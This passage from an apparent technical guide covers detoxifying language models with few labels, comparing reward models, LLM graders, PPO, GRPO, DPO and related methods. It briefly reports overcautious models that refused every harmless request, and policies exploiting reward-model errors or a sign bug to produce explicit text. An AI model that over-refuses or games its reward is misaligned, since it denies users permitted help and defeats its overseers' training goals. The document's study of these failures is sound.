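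On comments from a Canadian news site, PaLM with 80 labels performed about as well as a BERT model trained on the full data set of tens of thousands of comments. Both reached an AUC of 0.84 at recognising hostile comments. PaLM was much better at recognising sarcasm (0.81 against 0.64) and worse at recognising dismissive comments (0.74 against 0.82).

However, these results took more than 80 labels. Half the training examples came from the class the classifier was meant to detect, although only 2.6% of the news comments in the full training data were hostile. Mozes and colleagues could pick out 40 hostile comments because somebody had already labelled the whole set. Someone labelling comments at random would need to read about 1,500 to find 40. They also saved a version of the prompt vectors after each of 20 epochs and chose the best one using up to 500 further labelled examples. That brings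 the total for the 80-label classifiers to as many as 580 labels, though fewer would probably be enough to choose a version.

T5 seems to have failed completely with 80 labels. On a test set where one message in ten is toxic, a classifier could score 0.18 by flagging every message. Mozes and colleagues explain that T5 tended to predict the more common class when it had little data, and conclude that prompt tuning needs far fewer labels as models get larger.

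The number of weight updates may also have mattered. For the dialogue and news tests, the researchers trained T5 in batches of 32, which gives about 50 updates over 20 epochs with 80 examples. PaLM, trained in batches of 4, received 400. In a separate test on whether answers to controversial questions were neutral and well explained, T5 received 1,000 updates. With 80 labels, it reached AUCs between 0.76 and 0.96 on that test, compared with 0.49 to 0.57 on the news comments. The researchers suggest that this task was easier or had better labels, which may well be true, but the longer training could also explain the difference. A developer whose small model fails on 80 labels should try training it for longer before paying for more labels.

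### Two thousand comparisons

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that reward models needed far more data. In place of human labellers, they used a gold reward model with 6 billion weights to choose the better of two responses to a wide range of instructions. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion weights, to predict its choices. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the loss was barely better than chance at every size. Above that, all the reward models improved with more data.

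Training the reward model for four epochs instead of one made no difference to the gold reward model's scores for the resulting text, while training on four times as many comparisons raised them substantially. Noisy labels can't explain the threshold either, because the labels always favored the text that the gold reward model scored higher.

The gap between 80 and 2,000 is probably due to the difference in tasks. General preference depends on accuracy, completeness, tone, length and much else. Two responses from the same model often differ a little on several of these, and a comparison shows only which response was better overall. Toxicity is a single attribute, and the difference between an insult and an ordinary remark is usually large. Consistent with this, Ziegler and colleagues used far fewer comparisons for style than for summaries.

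The two studies also counted different things. Mozes and colleagues deliberately included 40 toxic texts among their 80 labeled examples. At the 2% rate assumed earlier, only about 80 of 2,000 random comparisons would include a toxic text. A project that collects comparisons at random could therefore need thousands of them, even if 80 well-chosen labels would be enough.

Model size may explain some of the gap, since PaLM was about 20 times as large as Gao and colleagues' largest reward model. Krause and Chang's results on advertisements support this explanation, because a few hundred expert labels helped their larger model much more than their smaller one. But among Gao and colleagues' reward models, which varied in size by a factor of 1,000, the larger ones did not pass the threshold much earlier. Gao and colleagues add that this contradicts other results at OpenAI and could be peculiar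 to their set-up. Training the same model on both kinds of task would show how much each explanation contributes, but neither they nor Mozes and colleagues did this.

Newer models still need a lot of data when the goal is general. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, trained three open models, each with 7 or 8 billion weights, on human comparisons. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which skips the reward model and trains the policy directly on the comparisons, so their results are only indirect evidence about the threshold. With 76 to 769 helpfulness comparisons from their best human data set, the models performed about as they had before training, but with 10,000 they clearly improved. In summarisation, training on few labels did harm. One model's summaries beat the reference summaries 41% of the time before training, 20% after training on 230 comparisons,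 and 42% after 6,000.

Gwern Branwen's *GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation* shows how training a language model with a poor reward model can fail. Between November 2019 and January 2020, Branwen spent more than 40 hours comparing pairs of folk tunes that a small version of GPT-2 had written in a text notation. This produced about 7,400 comparisons, a slight overcount because each tie counted twice. The training often ended with GPT-2 repeating one note. In a final blind test, Branwen preferred the trained model's tune in 93 of 210 pairs (44%), no better than chance.

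Branwen suspects there were too few ratings, but other problems may have contributed. The paired tunes had nothing in common, so a rating gave little indication of what made one tune better. Ziegler and colleagues had compared continuations of the same opening, which Branwen likens to studying twins instead of strangers. The script also rated broken tunes automatically, and these ratings eventually outnumbered the human ones by more than two to one. The reward model may have learned to recognise faulty notation instead of good music. The same could happen in a detoxification project if its training set were filled with easy cases, such as strings of slurs.

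Branwen describes a more encouraging result on a task closer to detoxification. Peng and colleagues (2020) used a classifier from earlier work to train GPT-2 to write fewer descriptions of offensive or antisocial behaviour, and the rate of such descriptions fell by half. The classifier was trained on *Goofus and Gallant*, a children's comic strip about bad and good manners, and on about 1,000 other labelled examples. However, Peng and colleagues combined the classifier's score with ordinary fine-tuning on science fiction, so the reward was not the only influence on the model.

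### Borrowed and invented examples

A team with few labels can borrow some from a related task. After finding that five examples were too few, Balashankar and colleagues searched the other abuse categories for the 100 comments most similar to those five and added them to the training set. With prompt tuning, average AUC on the new category rose from 0.77 to 0.90. Full fine-tuning on the same examples reached only 0.82, which is further evidence for training few weights. The similarity of the added examples seems to matter, because in a parallel test on moral judgements, 100 random examples from the other categories hardly helped.

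The abuse categories overlap, though, so the new category was never entirely new. For example, the labels "toxic" and "obscene" had a correlation of 0.68. A reward model trained on borrowed labels also learns the original labellers' policy. If a forum for abuse survivors borrows examples from a data set whose labellers marked every slur as toxic, its reward model will learn that rule. It would be sensible for the project's own labellers to check the borrowed examples, which is faster than finding new ones.

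Other researchers create new examples. *GFRIEND* (2025) starts from a few labelled comparisons and has a language model reason through them several times, which produces more comparisons with finer grades of preference. It reports reward models that perform about as well as those trained on large data sets. *Limited Preference Data?* (2025) creates artificial comparisons between the numerical representations that a language model computes from text, so it doesn't need to generate and judge new responses. Both methods target general preferences rather than toxicity in particular. Artificial variations can also only cover kinds of abuse that resemble something in the original sample.

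Banerjee and colleagues give the clearest figures on cost. They had one language model write conversations with two possible replies, and a larger one choose the better reply by a majority of 32 votes. Each helpfulness comparison cost about 1 cent, while a human one cost an estimated $1.30. A few hundred dollars of machine labels produced most of the improvement, and human labels did no better at any budget where the researchers compared the two. Spending more on machine labels brought little further gain, plausibly because the same two models produced them all. Mixing human and machine labels in one training run didn't help either. With a budget of $13,000, the mixtures generally did worse than the better source alone.

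A third language model decided which replies were better in the final tests, so the result depends partly on how well its judgments match people's. To check this, two of the researchers judged 50 comparisons for each task. On helpfulness, the model agreed with them 72% and 76% of the time, and they agreed with each other 80% of the time. That is reassuring, but with only 50 comparisons, the true rate behind the measured 76% could easily be 64% or 88%. For the model that supplied the training labels, the paper reports only that its repeated votes agreed with its own majority about 90% of the time, which measures consistency but not accuracy.

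### A large model as judge

A large language model can also supply the reward directly, with human labels used to check and correct its judgements. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) describe a method of this kind, developed by OpenAI, in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*. In *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*, OpenAI presents the method as a way to make models safer without collecting extensive human data, and says it has put the method into practice.

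The researchers wanted a chatbot to refuse harmful requests briefly and politely while still answering harmless ones. They broke this policy into simple statements about a reply, such as "Response contains a short apology" or that it judges the user. A large language model, the grader, estimated the probability that each statement was true. The method then added a weighted sum of these probabilities to the score from an ordinary reward model for helpfulness:

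total reward = helpfulness score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Nφ_N

Each φ is one of the grader's probabilities, or a combination of several, and each w is a weight. Each type of reply had only about 20 weights, so fitting them took minutes on a laptop. The researchers fitted the weights on machine-written replies already ranked by the policy's rules, and found that about 300 prompts per category were enough.

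The researchers labelled only 518 replies by hand and used them to improve the grader's instructions. Larger graders were much more accurate. On those replies, the smallest model judged about 44% of the statements correctly, the middle two about 68% and 75%, and the largest, comparable in size to GPT-4, about 94%. These figures are probably slightly too high, because the researchers had adjusted the instructions using the same replies.

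Unlike most of the evidence on few labels, this study used PPO to train language models with the resulting reward. When people judged the replies, the model trained with rules avoided unsafe content 97% of the time and answered 97% of harmless requests. A model trained on a larger set of human safety comparisons never produced unsafe content but answered only 85% of harmless requests. The F1 score, which combines the two figures, was 97.1 for the rules and 91.7 for the human comparisons. However, a model with no special safety training scored 95.8, because it rarely refused anything and was already safe 94% of the time.

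Mu and colleagues also cut the human data to 518 replies and trained a smaller policy on it. This policy did slightly worse than those trained with the rules or the full human data, both on safety and on harmless requests. The researchers suspect that 518 replies were too few to teach the reward model which requests should be refused and which answered. The labellers differed between the two sets of 518, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a small set of labels may be more useful for guiding a capable grader than for training a new reward model. The method also depended on a separate large data set for the helpfulness reward model and an existing moderation classifier to select the 6,700 safety prompts.

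After the same project's first run with human comparisons, the model refused every harmless request in the test. The comparisons had included too few needless refusals with low ratings, so the reward model had not learned that refusing could be wrong. A toxicity reward model could develop a similar fault if its labellers never see evasive or empty replies, or don't rate them low.

In 2025 and 2026, smaller models became available that were built to apply any written policy. *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) has 9 billion weights and runs on a single consumer graphics card. Its developers describe it as turning a machine-learning task into a policy-writing task. *Shieldstral* (2026), with 3 billion weights, takes a question about a text, such as whether it insults someone, and returns one continuous score, which is the form a reward needs. These models reduce the number of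 labels each user has to collect, but building them took a lot of data. *Shieldstral*'s developers gathered or generated about 54 million examples.

In an independent test, *Shieldstral* flagged many posts that people considered safe. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, labelled 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky, including 1,000 chosen at random. People judged 2.7% of the random posts unsafe, but *Shieldstral*, given Bluesky's policy, flagged 34%. A general-purpose model from the family it was built on flagged 10%. Part of the excess could come from a badly placed threshold, which adding a constant to every score would correct. But no constant will help if the model scores many ordinary posts below toxic ones.

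The same study compared a detailed written policy with examples of past decisions. On the random posts, the best model, Google's Gemini 3.5, had an F1 of 0.60 with the policy and 0.59 with ten examples for each category of violation. The most typical examples of each category worked best. Examples chosen for their similarity to the post under review made the models flag far too many posts.

Examples also made the models slower. Gemma 4, an open model, handled about 49 posts a minute with the written policy and about 10 with the examples. Scoring two million completions, as Ziegler and colleagues' training required, would take 28 days with the policy or 139 with the examples. These posts often contained images, so plain text would be quicker, and a developer could use more machines. Even so, it often makes sense to have a large model label several thousand texts once, then train a small reward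 model on its labels. *Skywork-Reward-V2* uses a version of this approach, with labels that people have verified guiding a language model as it labels a much larger set.

### Testing before use

Developers need some human labels that they use only for testing, whether the training labels come from people or a machine. Suppose a reward model correctly classifies 90 of 100 test texts. The standard error is the square root of 0.9 × 0.1 / 100, or 3 percentage points, so the model's true accuracy is roughly between 84% and 96%. With 400 texts and the same 90% score, the range narrows to between 87% and 93%. For one task, Krause and Chang reserved about 250 of their roughly 650 expert labels for testing.

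Accuracy can also mislead when toxic text is rare. If two of 100 texts are toxic, a reward model that accepts everything will be 98% accurate. A test set with 50 toxic texts avoids this problem, but if the reward model detects 90% of them, its true detection rate could still be between about 82% and 98%.

The mix of texts in the test matters as much as their number. In Majumdar and colleagues' study, four leading models all had an F1 of 0.92 on posts that Bluesky had already flagged, but between 0.41 and 0.60 on random posts. The 0.92 is barely better than the 0.91 that a model would have scored by labeling every flagged post unsafe, since people agreed that 84% of them were. A project should therefore test its reward model on random completions as well as on the toxic examples it deliberately collected.

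Testing repeatedly on the same texts makes the results too optimistic. If a developer trains ten reward models that are each right 90% of the time and make independent mistakes, the best score on a 100-text test will average about 94% through luck alone. Labels used to choose an epoch, a threshold or the wording of a grader's instructions should stay out of the final test. It is also best to keep all the completions of a prompt on the same side of the split between training and test data, since otherwise the reward model's test score may be inflated by prompts it was trained on.

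The training loop depends on how the reward model ranks completions of the same prompt, so it makes sense to test that ranking directly. Before training a policy, Mu and colleagues gathered four replies to each of a set of prompts that called for a refusal: an ideal refusal, two clumsy ones and one reply with the forbidden content. They counted how often the reward ranked a worse reply above the ideal one. The helpfulness reward model alone could hardly distinguish the replies, and adding the rules greatly reduced the errors. A detoxification project could run the same test with a friendly reply, a curt one, one that quotes an insult to reject it, and one that insults the user.

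A good result on held-out texts is some evidence that a reward model will stay reliable when a policy is trained against it. Gao and colleagues found weak support for the idea that reward models with the same held-out loss are equally robust, regardless of their size and amount of data. But the held-out texts usually come from the language model before training, and the policy will learn to write differently. Rare errors can also go undetected. Suppose one completion in 10,000 contains a kind of insult that the reward model wrongly gives a very high score. A test of 100 random completions would include no such insult 99% of the time. Over two million training completions, the policy would write about 200 of them even if training didn't change how it writes, and each would receive a very high reward.

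## Turning reward scores into weight updates

A reward model scores each completion, and reinforcement learning uses those scores to update the language model's weights. This works the same way whether the reward model learned from 80 labels or a million. But the published settings for toxicity come almost entirely from experiments with classifiers trained on very large datasets, so a project with few labels should treat them as a starting point.

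### The policy that training aims for

Training tries to raise the average reward while keeping the policy close to the reference model. The quantity to maximise is

J(π) = average of r(y) − β · KL(π, ρ)

where the average covers the completions that the policy writes. For any prompt, exactly one policy gives the highest J:

π*(y) = ρ(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z

In words, multiply each completion's original probability by e^(r/β), then divide by the total, Z, so that the new probabilities add up to 1. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof. Solving the formula for r(y) and substituting the result into J gives

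J(π) = β · ln Z − β · KL(π, π*)

Z doesn't depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is zero when two distributions match and positive otherwise. J is therefore highest when the policy equals π*.

The table applies the formula to the four invented completions of "My brother's new flatmate is" from the earlier example.

| Completion | Score | Original probability | Ideal, β = 10 | Ideal, β = 1 | Ideal, β = 0.1 |
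|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a nurse who works nights | 2.0 | 40% | 43% | 56% | 91% |
| tidier than he is | 1.8 | 30% | 32% | 34% | 9% |
| late with the rent again | 0.9 | 20% | 19% | 9% | under 0.001% |
| a useless idiot | −3.1 | 10% | 6% | 0.1% | almost 0 |
| *Average score* | | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| *KL divergence (nats)* | | 0 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.64 |

With β at 10, the insult remains common. At 1, it becomes rare, and the harmless completions remain reasonably common. At 0.1, the insult disappears, but the remark about the rent nearly disappears too, and the model mentions the nurse nine times out of ten.

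Doubling every score has the same effect as halving β, so a published β means little without the scale of the rewards. Ziegler and colleagues therefore rescaled their reward model so that its scores for the original model's text had a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With yes/no labels, the scale has a natural meaning, because e^r is the odds that people would accept the text. At β = 1, the ideal policy multiplies each completion's original probability by those odds.

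*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats the formula as a rule for updating beliefs. The reference model is the prior, the reward is the evidence, and π* is the result of combining them. On this view, the KL penalty is essential to the method. Without it, the ideal policy would write only the highest-scoring text, even with a perfect reward model, so in the example it would mention the nurse every time.

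A policy trained without the KL penalty may not write sensible sentences. Ziegler and colleagues rewarded GPT-2 for positive sentiment without this penalty, then gave it the opening of a love story. Two samples both continued with "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily".

Developers can't calculate π* directly because Z is a sum over every possible completion, and GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows about 10^94 completions of 20 tokens. Training has to approximate π* using samples. Ziegler and colleagues estimated how close they got by drawing many completions from the original model and reweighting them by e^(r/β). After two million training completions, their policy fell well short of the best reward available at its KL divergence, though longer training closed most of the gap.

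### From a score to a gradient

A gradient lists how much a quantity would change if each weight changed slightly. In ordinary fine-tuning, developers calculate the gradient of the logarithm of a text's probability, written ∇ln π(y), and move the weights in that direction to make the text more likely. A policy gradient does the same with the model's own completions, but multiplies each one's gradient by its score:

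gradient of the average reward = average of r(y) · ∇ln π(y)

The formula follows from the definition of the average reward, which is the sum of π(y) · r(y) over all completions. Changing the weights changes only the probabilities π(y), so the gradient is the sum of r(y) · ∇π(y). Because ∇π(y) equals π(y) · ∇ln π(y), the gradient is also the average of r(y) · ∇ln π(y) over the policy's completions, which developers can estimate from a few samples. The calculation uses only the reward model's score, so a person or an outside service could supply the reward instead.

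With few samples the estimate is noisy. Suppose the reward model added 10 to all four scores in the example, giving 12.0, 11.8, 10.9 and 6.9. The ideal policy would stay the same, but every score would now be positive, so each update would raise the probability of whichever completions were sampled, including the insult. The insult would become rarer only because other completions were sampled more often and their probabilities were raised more strongly. A batch that contained several insults by chance could make insults more common.

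Subtracting a baseline from every score fixes this. The score minus the baseline is called the advantage. If the baseline is close to the average score, the insult has a negative advantage, and the update makes it less likely. Subtracting the baseline leaves the average direction of the update unchanged, because the probabilities always add up to 1 and so the average of ∇ln π(y) is zero.

The score in these formulas is normally the adjusted reward, which includes the KL penalty. If the policy is about 20 times as likely as the reference model to generate a completion, the log ratio is 3. With a β of 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 × 3 = 0.3, which lowers a reward of 2.0 to 1.7. If the policy is instead about 20 times less likely to generate the completion, the log ratio is −3 and the reward rises from 2.0 to 2.3. This bonus helps bring back harmless text that training has suppressed.

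The penalty also determines which policy training converges to. At the ideal policy for β = 1 in the table, the remark about the nurse has a score of 2.0 and a penalty of 0.34, for a net reward of 1.66. The insult has a score of −3.1 and a bonus of 4.76, which also comes to 1.66. All four completions have the same net reward, so every advantage is zero and the updates average to zero.

### Limiting the size of each update

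Writing completions takes much of the training time, so developers like to use each batch for several updates. After the first update, however, the samples come from an outdated version of the policy. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, report that repeating the plain policy gradient on the same samples often led to destructively large changes. Their solution, PPO, tracks how far each token's probability has moved since the policy wrote the batch:

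ratio = new probability / probability when sampled

PPO then maximises the smaller of two quantities:

ratio × advantage

clip(ratio, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × advantage

The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest limit. Suppose ε is 0.2 and a token had a probability of 10% when the policy wrote it. If its advantage is positive, raising the probability increases the PPO objective up to 12% but not beyond. If the advantage is negative, lowering the probability increases the objective only down to 8%. When a probability has moved in the wrong direction, the unclipped quantity is smaller, so the full correction still applies.

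Schulman and colleagues compared versions of the method on seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. The version that used clipping with ε at 0.2 averaged 0.82. The best version that penalised the KL divergence between successive policies averaged 0.74, and a version with neither clipping nor a penalty averaged −0.39. These tasks involve no text, but most later work on language models, including GRPO below, kept the clipping.

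Clipping doesn't replace the penalty for moving away from the reference model, because it compares the policy only with the policy at the start of the current batch. A token whose probability grew by 20% in each of 20 batches would end up about 38 times as likely as before. Ziegler and colleagues therefore used both limits, as did Faal and Schmitt.

PPO usually gets its baseline from a value network, a separate model that predicts the final reward from the text so far. The computer then has to hold the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value network in memory, and the value network's early predictions are poor. Instead of using a value network, Faal and Schmitt generated a greedy completion for each prompt, choosing the most likely token at every step, and used its reward as the baseline. If the greedy completion scores 1.5 and the sampled one scores −2, the advantage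 is −3.5. This method requires one extra completion per prompt. A weakness is that a slightly less toxic sample gets a positive advantage when the greedy completion is itself toxic.

### Comparing completions in a group

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) takes its baseline from several completions of the same prompt. Researchers at the AI company DeepSeek introduced it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) to train a model on mathematics. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains, GRPO saves memory by dropping the value network, but developers usually sample far more completions per prompt than with PPO.

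Suppose the policy writes four completions of a prompt and the reward model scores them 2, 1, −3 and 0. The group's mean is 0. The squared differences from the mean are 4, 1, 9 and 0, which average 3.5, so the standard deviation is about 1.87. GRPO subtracts the mean from each score and divides by the standard deviation:

| Score | Advantage | Effect of the update |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.07 | more likely |
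| 1 | 0.53 | more likely, with half the push |
| −3 | −1.60 | less likely |
| 0 | 0 | no direct push |

Every token in a completion gets the same advantage. If the completion that scored −3 was "a useless idiot", the update makes the word "a" less likely along with the insult. Over many groups, the effect on "a" mostly cancels out because "a" also begins plenty of good completions, whereas "idiot" rarely appears in them.

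Dividing by the standard deviation can turn a small difference in score between harmless completions into a strong training signal. For example, if four harmless completions score 2.0, 1.9, 2.1 and 2.0, their standard deviation is only 0.07, so the one that scored 1.9 gets an advantage of −1.41, nearly as low as the −1.60 for the insult above. If most prompts produce only harmless completions, much of the training will consist of signals like this, and a small set of labels gives the reward model little basis for such fine distinctions.

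TRL, a widely used open-source training library from the AI model hosting company Hugging Face, offers two remedies. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* describes one setting that turns off the division and another that divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch. Under the batch setting, one insult elsewhere in the batch would keep the 0.1 difference small. Without any division, the size of the updates depends on the scale of the rewards, so a developer may have to adjust the learning rate.

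*DeepSeekMath* also moved the KL penalty out of the reward and into the quantity being maximised. For each token, it estimates the divergence as

ρ/π − ln(ρ/π) − 1

which is never negative and has the right average. If the policy gives a token a probability of 20% and the reference model gave it 10%, the estimate is 0.19. The researchers set β to 0.04, sampled 64 completions per question and made one update per batch. With a single update the ratio is always 1, so the clipping has no effect.

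Several studies found that GRPO worked without the KL penalty, and many developers now leave it out. TRL therefore sets β to 0 by default. The studies mostly concern reasoning tasks whose answers a program can check. For example, *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) trains models to use tools in mathematics without the penalty, using rewards from a rule-based checker. Strange wording doesn't make a correct sum wrong, but it does make a toxicity classifier's scores less reliable, so anyone using GRPO for detoxification should choose β deliberately.

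*Text Detoxification* kept the penalty when it applied GRPO to rewriting toxic sentences. It first fine-tuned a model on 20% of a dataset of human rewrites, then used that model as the reference for GRPO. The paper describes the method as needing only 20% of the annotated data, but that figure applies only to the rewrites used for fine-tuning. The reward classifier was trained on the dataset's training set, apparently all of it, so the result doesn't show that a fifth of the labels is enough for the whole process.

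### Settings that matter for toxicity

Hugging Face's *Detoxifying a Language Model using PPO* is a practical recipe for models with 125 million to 6 billion weights. The reward came from a ready-made hate speech classifier. Faal and Schmitt describe their settings in similar detail.

The recipe's developers tried several forms of reward and found that training went most smoothly with the classifier's logit (its raw score) for "neutral" instead of the probability. They give no figures, but this is probably because the logit distinguishes better between toxic texts. Suppose one insult has a logit of −6 and a milder one has −3. Their probabilities of being acceptable are 0.2% and 4.7%, so a reward based on probability barely distinguishes them. The logits differ by 3, which pushes a policy that writes mostly insults towards milder ones. But logits have no upper limit, so raising a harmless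 text from 6 to 9 adds as much reward as turning the nastier insult into the milder one, although it raises the probability only from 99.8% to 99.99%. A developer could cap the logit at, say, 4 to remove most of the reward for improving texts that are already harmless.

The choice of prompts matters because the policy learns only from its own completions. If 2% of completions are toxic, a group of four contains at least one toxic completion 8% of the time, and a group of 64 does 73% of the time. If 20% are toxic, a group of four contains at least one 59% of the time. Hugging Face therefore used only prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts* with a toxicity score above 0.3. Faal and Schmitt trained on the full range of prompts, except those they kept for testing. A filtered set gives more signal per completion, but the policy then trains mainly on hostile prompts. Including some ordinary prompts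 would show whether training had also changed its behaviour on those.

Both projects used short texts. The Hugging Face prompts were 10 to 15 tokens long, and the policy added about 30. Making the prompts somewhat shorter or longer didn't affect how well training converged, though longer prompts led to more toxic output. Faal and Schmitt's completions had at most 20 tokens. Short completions take little compute and make it easier to connect a score to the words responsible for it. However, a chatbot's answer may be several hundred tokens long, and this kind of training gives no direct feedback on anything after the first few dozen.

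A KL target also has to be read relative to completion length, because a completion's log ratio is the sum of its tokens' log ratios. Faal and Schmitt's 18 nats over 20 tokens is 0.9 nats per token. Ziegler and colleagues used 24-token completions and aimed for 6 nats on descriptive writing and 10 on cheerful writing, or about 0.25 and 0.42 nats per token.

Neither project could aim for a KL divergence by fixing β in advance. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β sometimes ended up at quite different divergences, so they adjusted it during training, and Faal and Schmitt adopted a version of their rule:

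new β = β · (1 + 0.1 · e)

Here e is the current divergence divided by the target, minus 1, limited to between −0.1 and 0.1. If the policy has drifted too far, the rule raises β by at most 1% per update. At that rate β takes about 70 updates to double, which is too slow to stop a sudden collapse. The rule also lowers β when the divergence is below the target. Faal and Schmitt started β at 0.1, and the rule kept reducing the penalty while the policy was still close to the reference model. Training therefore moves the policy toward the target divergence, even if a smaller change would have removed the toxicity.

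Hugging Face's developers found the largest models hard to train, and too high a learning rate (the size of each step) could easily make them collapse suddenly. Faal and Schmitt used a learning rate of 0.000011 for a model with 124 million weights, while *DeepSeekMath* used 0.000001 for one with 7 billion. Larger batches made training smoother in the Hugging Face runs and improved the test results.

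Memory was the other constraint. The 6-billion-weight model takes up about 24 gigabytes at full precision, and PPO also needs a reference copy. To fit everything on one 40-gigabyte graphics card, the developers stored the weights at half precision and froze the early layers so that the policy and reference model could share them. The 6-billion-weight model improved least, and the developers suspect that freezing fewer layers would help.

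### The reversed sign

A sign error can make the same method train a model towards the worst possible text. This happened in a run by Ziegler and colleagues, which left GPT-2 writing only sexually explicit text. The adjusted reward explains why that text was still fluent.

Reversing the reward usually produces gibberish, which is easy to spot. If the whole adjusted reward changes sign, it becomes

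−r(y) + β · ln[π(y) / ρ(y)]

and the second term now rewards the policy for moving away from normal English. But the error in this run also reversed the sign of the KL penalty itself. The researchers' description implies that the two reversals cancelled out for that term, leaving

−r(y) − β · ln[π(y) / ρ(y)]

The policy therefore stayed close to fluent English while training pushed it toward the text that people would rate worst. In the flatmate example with β = 1, the optimal policy under this formula would raise the insult's probability from 10% to 92%.

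Labelers were told to rate explicit text very low so that the model would not produce it. With the sign of the reward reversed, those low ratings gave explicit text the highest reward, even when the prompt was innocent.

OpenAI suggested a safeguard modelled on the Andon cord in Toyota's factories, which lets any worker halt the production line. With a similar mechanism, a labeller who saw a run going wrong could have stopped it. A detoxification project can do an even simpler check before training by passing ten polite texts and ten insults through the exact code that computes the reward and confirming that the polite ones get higher rewards. During training, it can also score samples with a separate classifier and halt the run automatically if toxicity rises.

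### Choosing among completions

A developer can use the reward model without changing any weights. In best-of-n sampling, the original model writes n completions of a prompt, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. With four samples in the flatmate example, the user sees an insult only if all four are insults, which happens one time in 10,000. The user sees the remark about the nurse 87% of the time.

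Best-of-n is a fairly mild form of optimisation because its KL divergence from the original model is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, or 0.64 nats for four samples and 1.8 for 16. Matching the 18 nats in Faal and Schmitt's experiment would take about 180 million samples per prompt.

Best-of-4 requires four completions and four scores for every reply, and the user can't see any text until the model has finished all four completions. Three of the four are discarded, so after about 670,000 replies, best-of-4 has discarded more completions than the two million that Ziegler and colleagues used in their training run.

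Rejection takes less compute when toxic text is rare. The model writes one completion, and the system replaces it only if its score is below a threshold. If 2% of completions fail, the system needs only 1.02 attempts per reply on average. However, the threshold has to correspond to a real boundary between acceptable and toxic text, which comparisons alone can't provide. Korbak and colleagues explain that rejection and KL-penalised training can aim for the same target distribution. Training adjusts the weights to bring the policy close to the target, while rejection leaves the weights unchanged and filters the model's samples to match the target.

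Developers can also fine-tune the model on its best completions, which avoids the extra computation for each reply. *DeepSeekMath* compared versions of this method with GRPO on a small mathematics model. Fine-tuning on correct answers from the original model worked less well than repeatedly collecting new answers from the current one, and the gap widened during training. GRPO worked better than both. Fine-tuning only raised the probability of correct answers, and did so equally, whereas GRPO also lowered the probability of wrong ones. This suggests that training on polite text alone is a weak way to remove insults, though the experiment didn't test toxicity.

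### Reward tokens

*Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) trains a language model on both its toxic and its polite text, labeled so that the model can tell them apart. The researchers collected completions from GPT-2, scored them with Perspective, and sorted them by score into five equal groups, each with its own special token. They then trained the model to predict each completion from its prompt and its group's token. To generate new text, they always gave the model the token for the least toxic group. They added the new completions to the pool, sorted it again, and repeated the cycle.

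*Quark* trains the model with ordinary next-token prediction and a KL penalty, so it needs neither a value network nor PPO's clipping. Lu and colleagues report that it reduced toxicity somewhat more than their version of PPO, with fewer parameters and less training time.

*Quark* uses only the order of the scores, so logits and probabilities work equally well as rewards, and one extremely high score can't dominate an update. But equal-sized groups work poorly when toxicity is rare. If 2% of the pool is toxic, at least 90% of the lowest-scoring fifth is harmless, and that group's token mainly represents ordinary text that the reward model rates below other ordinary text. Lu and colleagues reduced this problem by training on prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts*, which draw out more toxic completions. A small project could also choose its own group boundaries, for example by reserving one token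 for text with a logit below zero.

### Training on ranked pairs

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) turns the formula for the ideal policy around. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out the steps. If π* is the ideal policy for some reward, then that reward must be

r(y) = β · ln[π*(y) / ρ(y)] + β · ln Z

A comparison depends only on the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the Z terms cancel. Developers can therefore put the policy's own log ratios into the Bradley–Terry loss where the reward model's scores would go. If A is the better completion of the two, and

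d = β · (ln[π(A)/ρ(A)] − ln[π(B)/ρ(B)])

then the loss is −ln [1 / (1 + e^(−d))]. At the start the policy equals the reference model, so d is 0 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose that after some training the log ratio is 3 for the polite completion and −2 for the insult. With β at 0.1, d is 0.5 and the loss has fallen to 0.47.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced the method, reports that it performed as well as or better than PPO-based training with almost no tuning. The policy doesn't have to generate text during training, and no reward model has to be kept in memory.

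DPO can learn directly from human comparisons, but a few hundred are unlikely to change a language model reliably. A reward model trained on those comparisons can label many more pairs. The developer samples pairs of replies from the language model, ranks each pair with the reward model, and runs DPO on the results. It makes sense to keep only the pairs with a clear gap in score, such as an insult and a calm reply to the same prompt. DPO gives a pair the same label whether the gap is 5 or 0.05, so pairs of equally harmless replies would mostly train the language model on the reward model's noise.

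The pairs also go out of date, because they come from the original model while the policy gradually learns to write differently. The existing pairs then can't correct new faults that the policy develops, so the developer would have to sample and rank another batch.

### Scoring the pretraining data

The methods so far try to correct a model that has already learned to write abuse. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, used the scores during pretraining instead. They scored every sentence in 1.95 million documents (about 3.3 billion tokens) with a toxicity classifier called Detoxify, and placed a special "good" or "bad" token before each sentence according to its score. They then trained a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 from scratch on the marked text. When generating text with the model, they started its output with the "good" token.

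The model's text had an average toxicity score about a thirteenth of that of text from a normally trained model. The researchers also tried deleting the more toxic documents, which reduced toxicity well, but not as well as the special tokens. Marking the toxic text instead of deleting it lets the model still learn what abuse looks like, which it may need in order to discuss or recognise it. When the researchers pretrained a model normally and added the tokens only during fine-tuning, it remained considerably more toxic. That comparison didn't involve PPO, so it doesn't show that marking the data works better than reinforcement learning.

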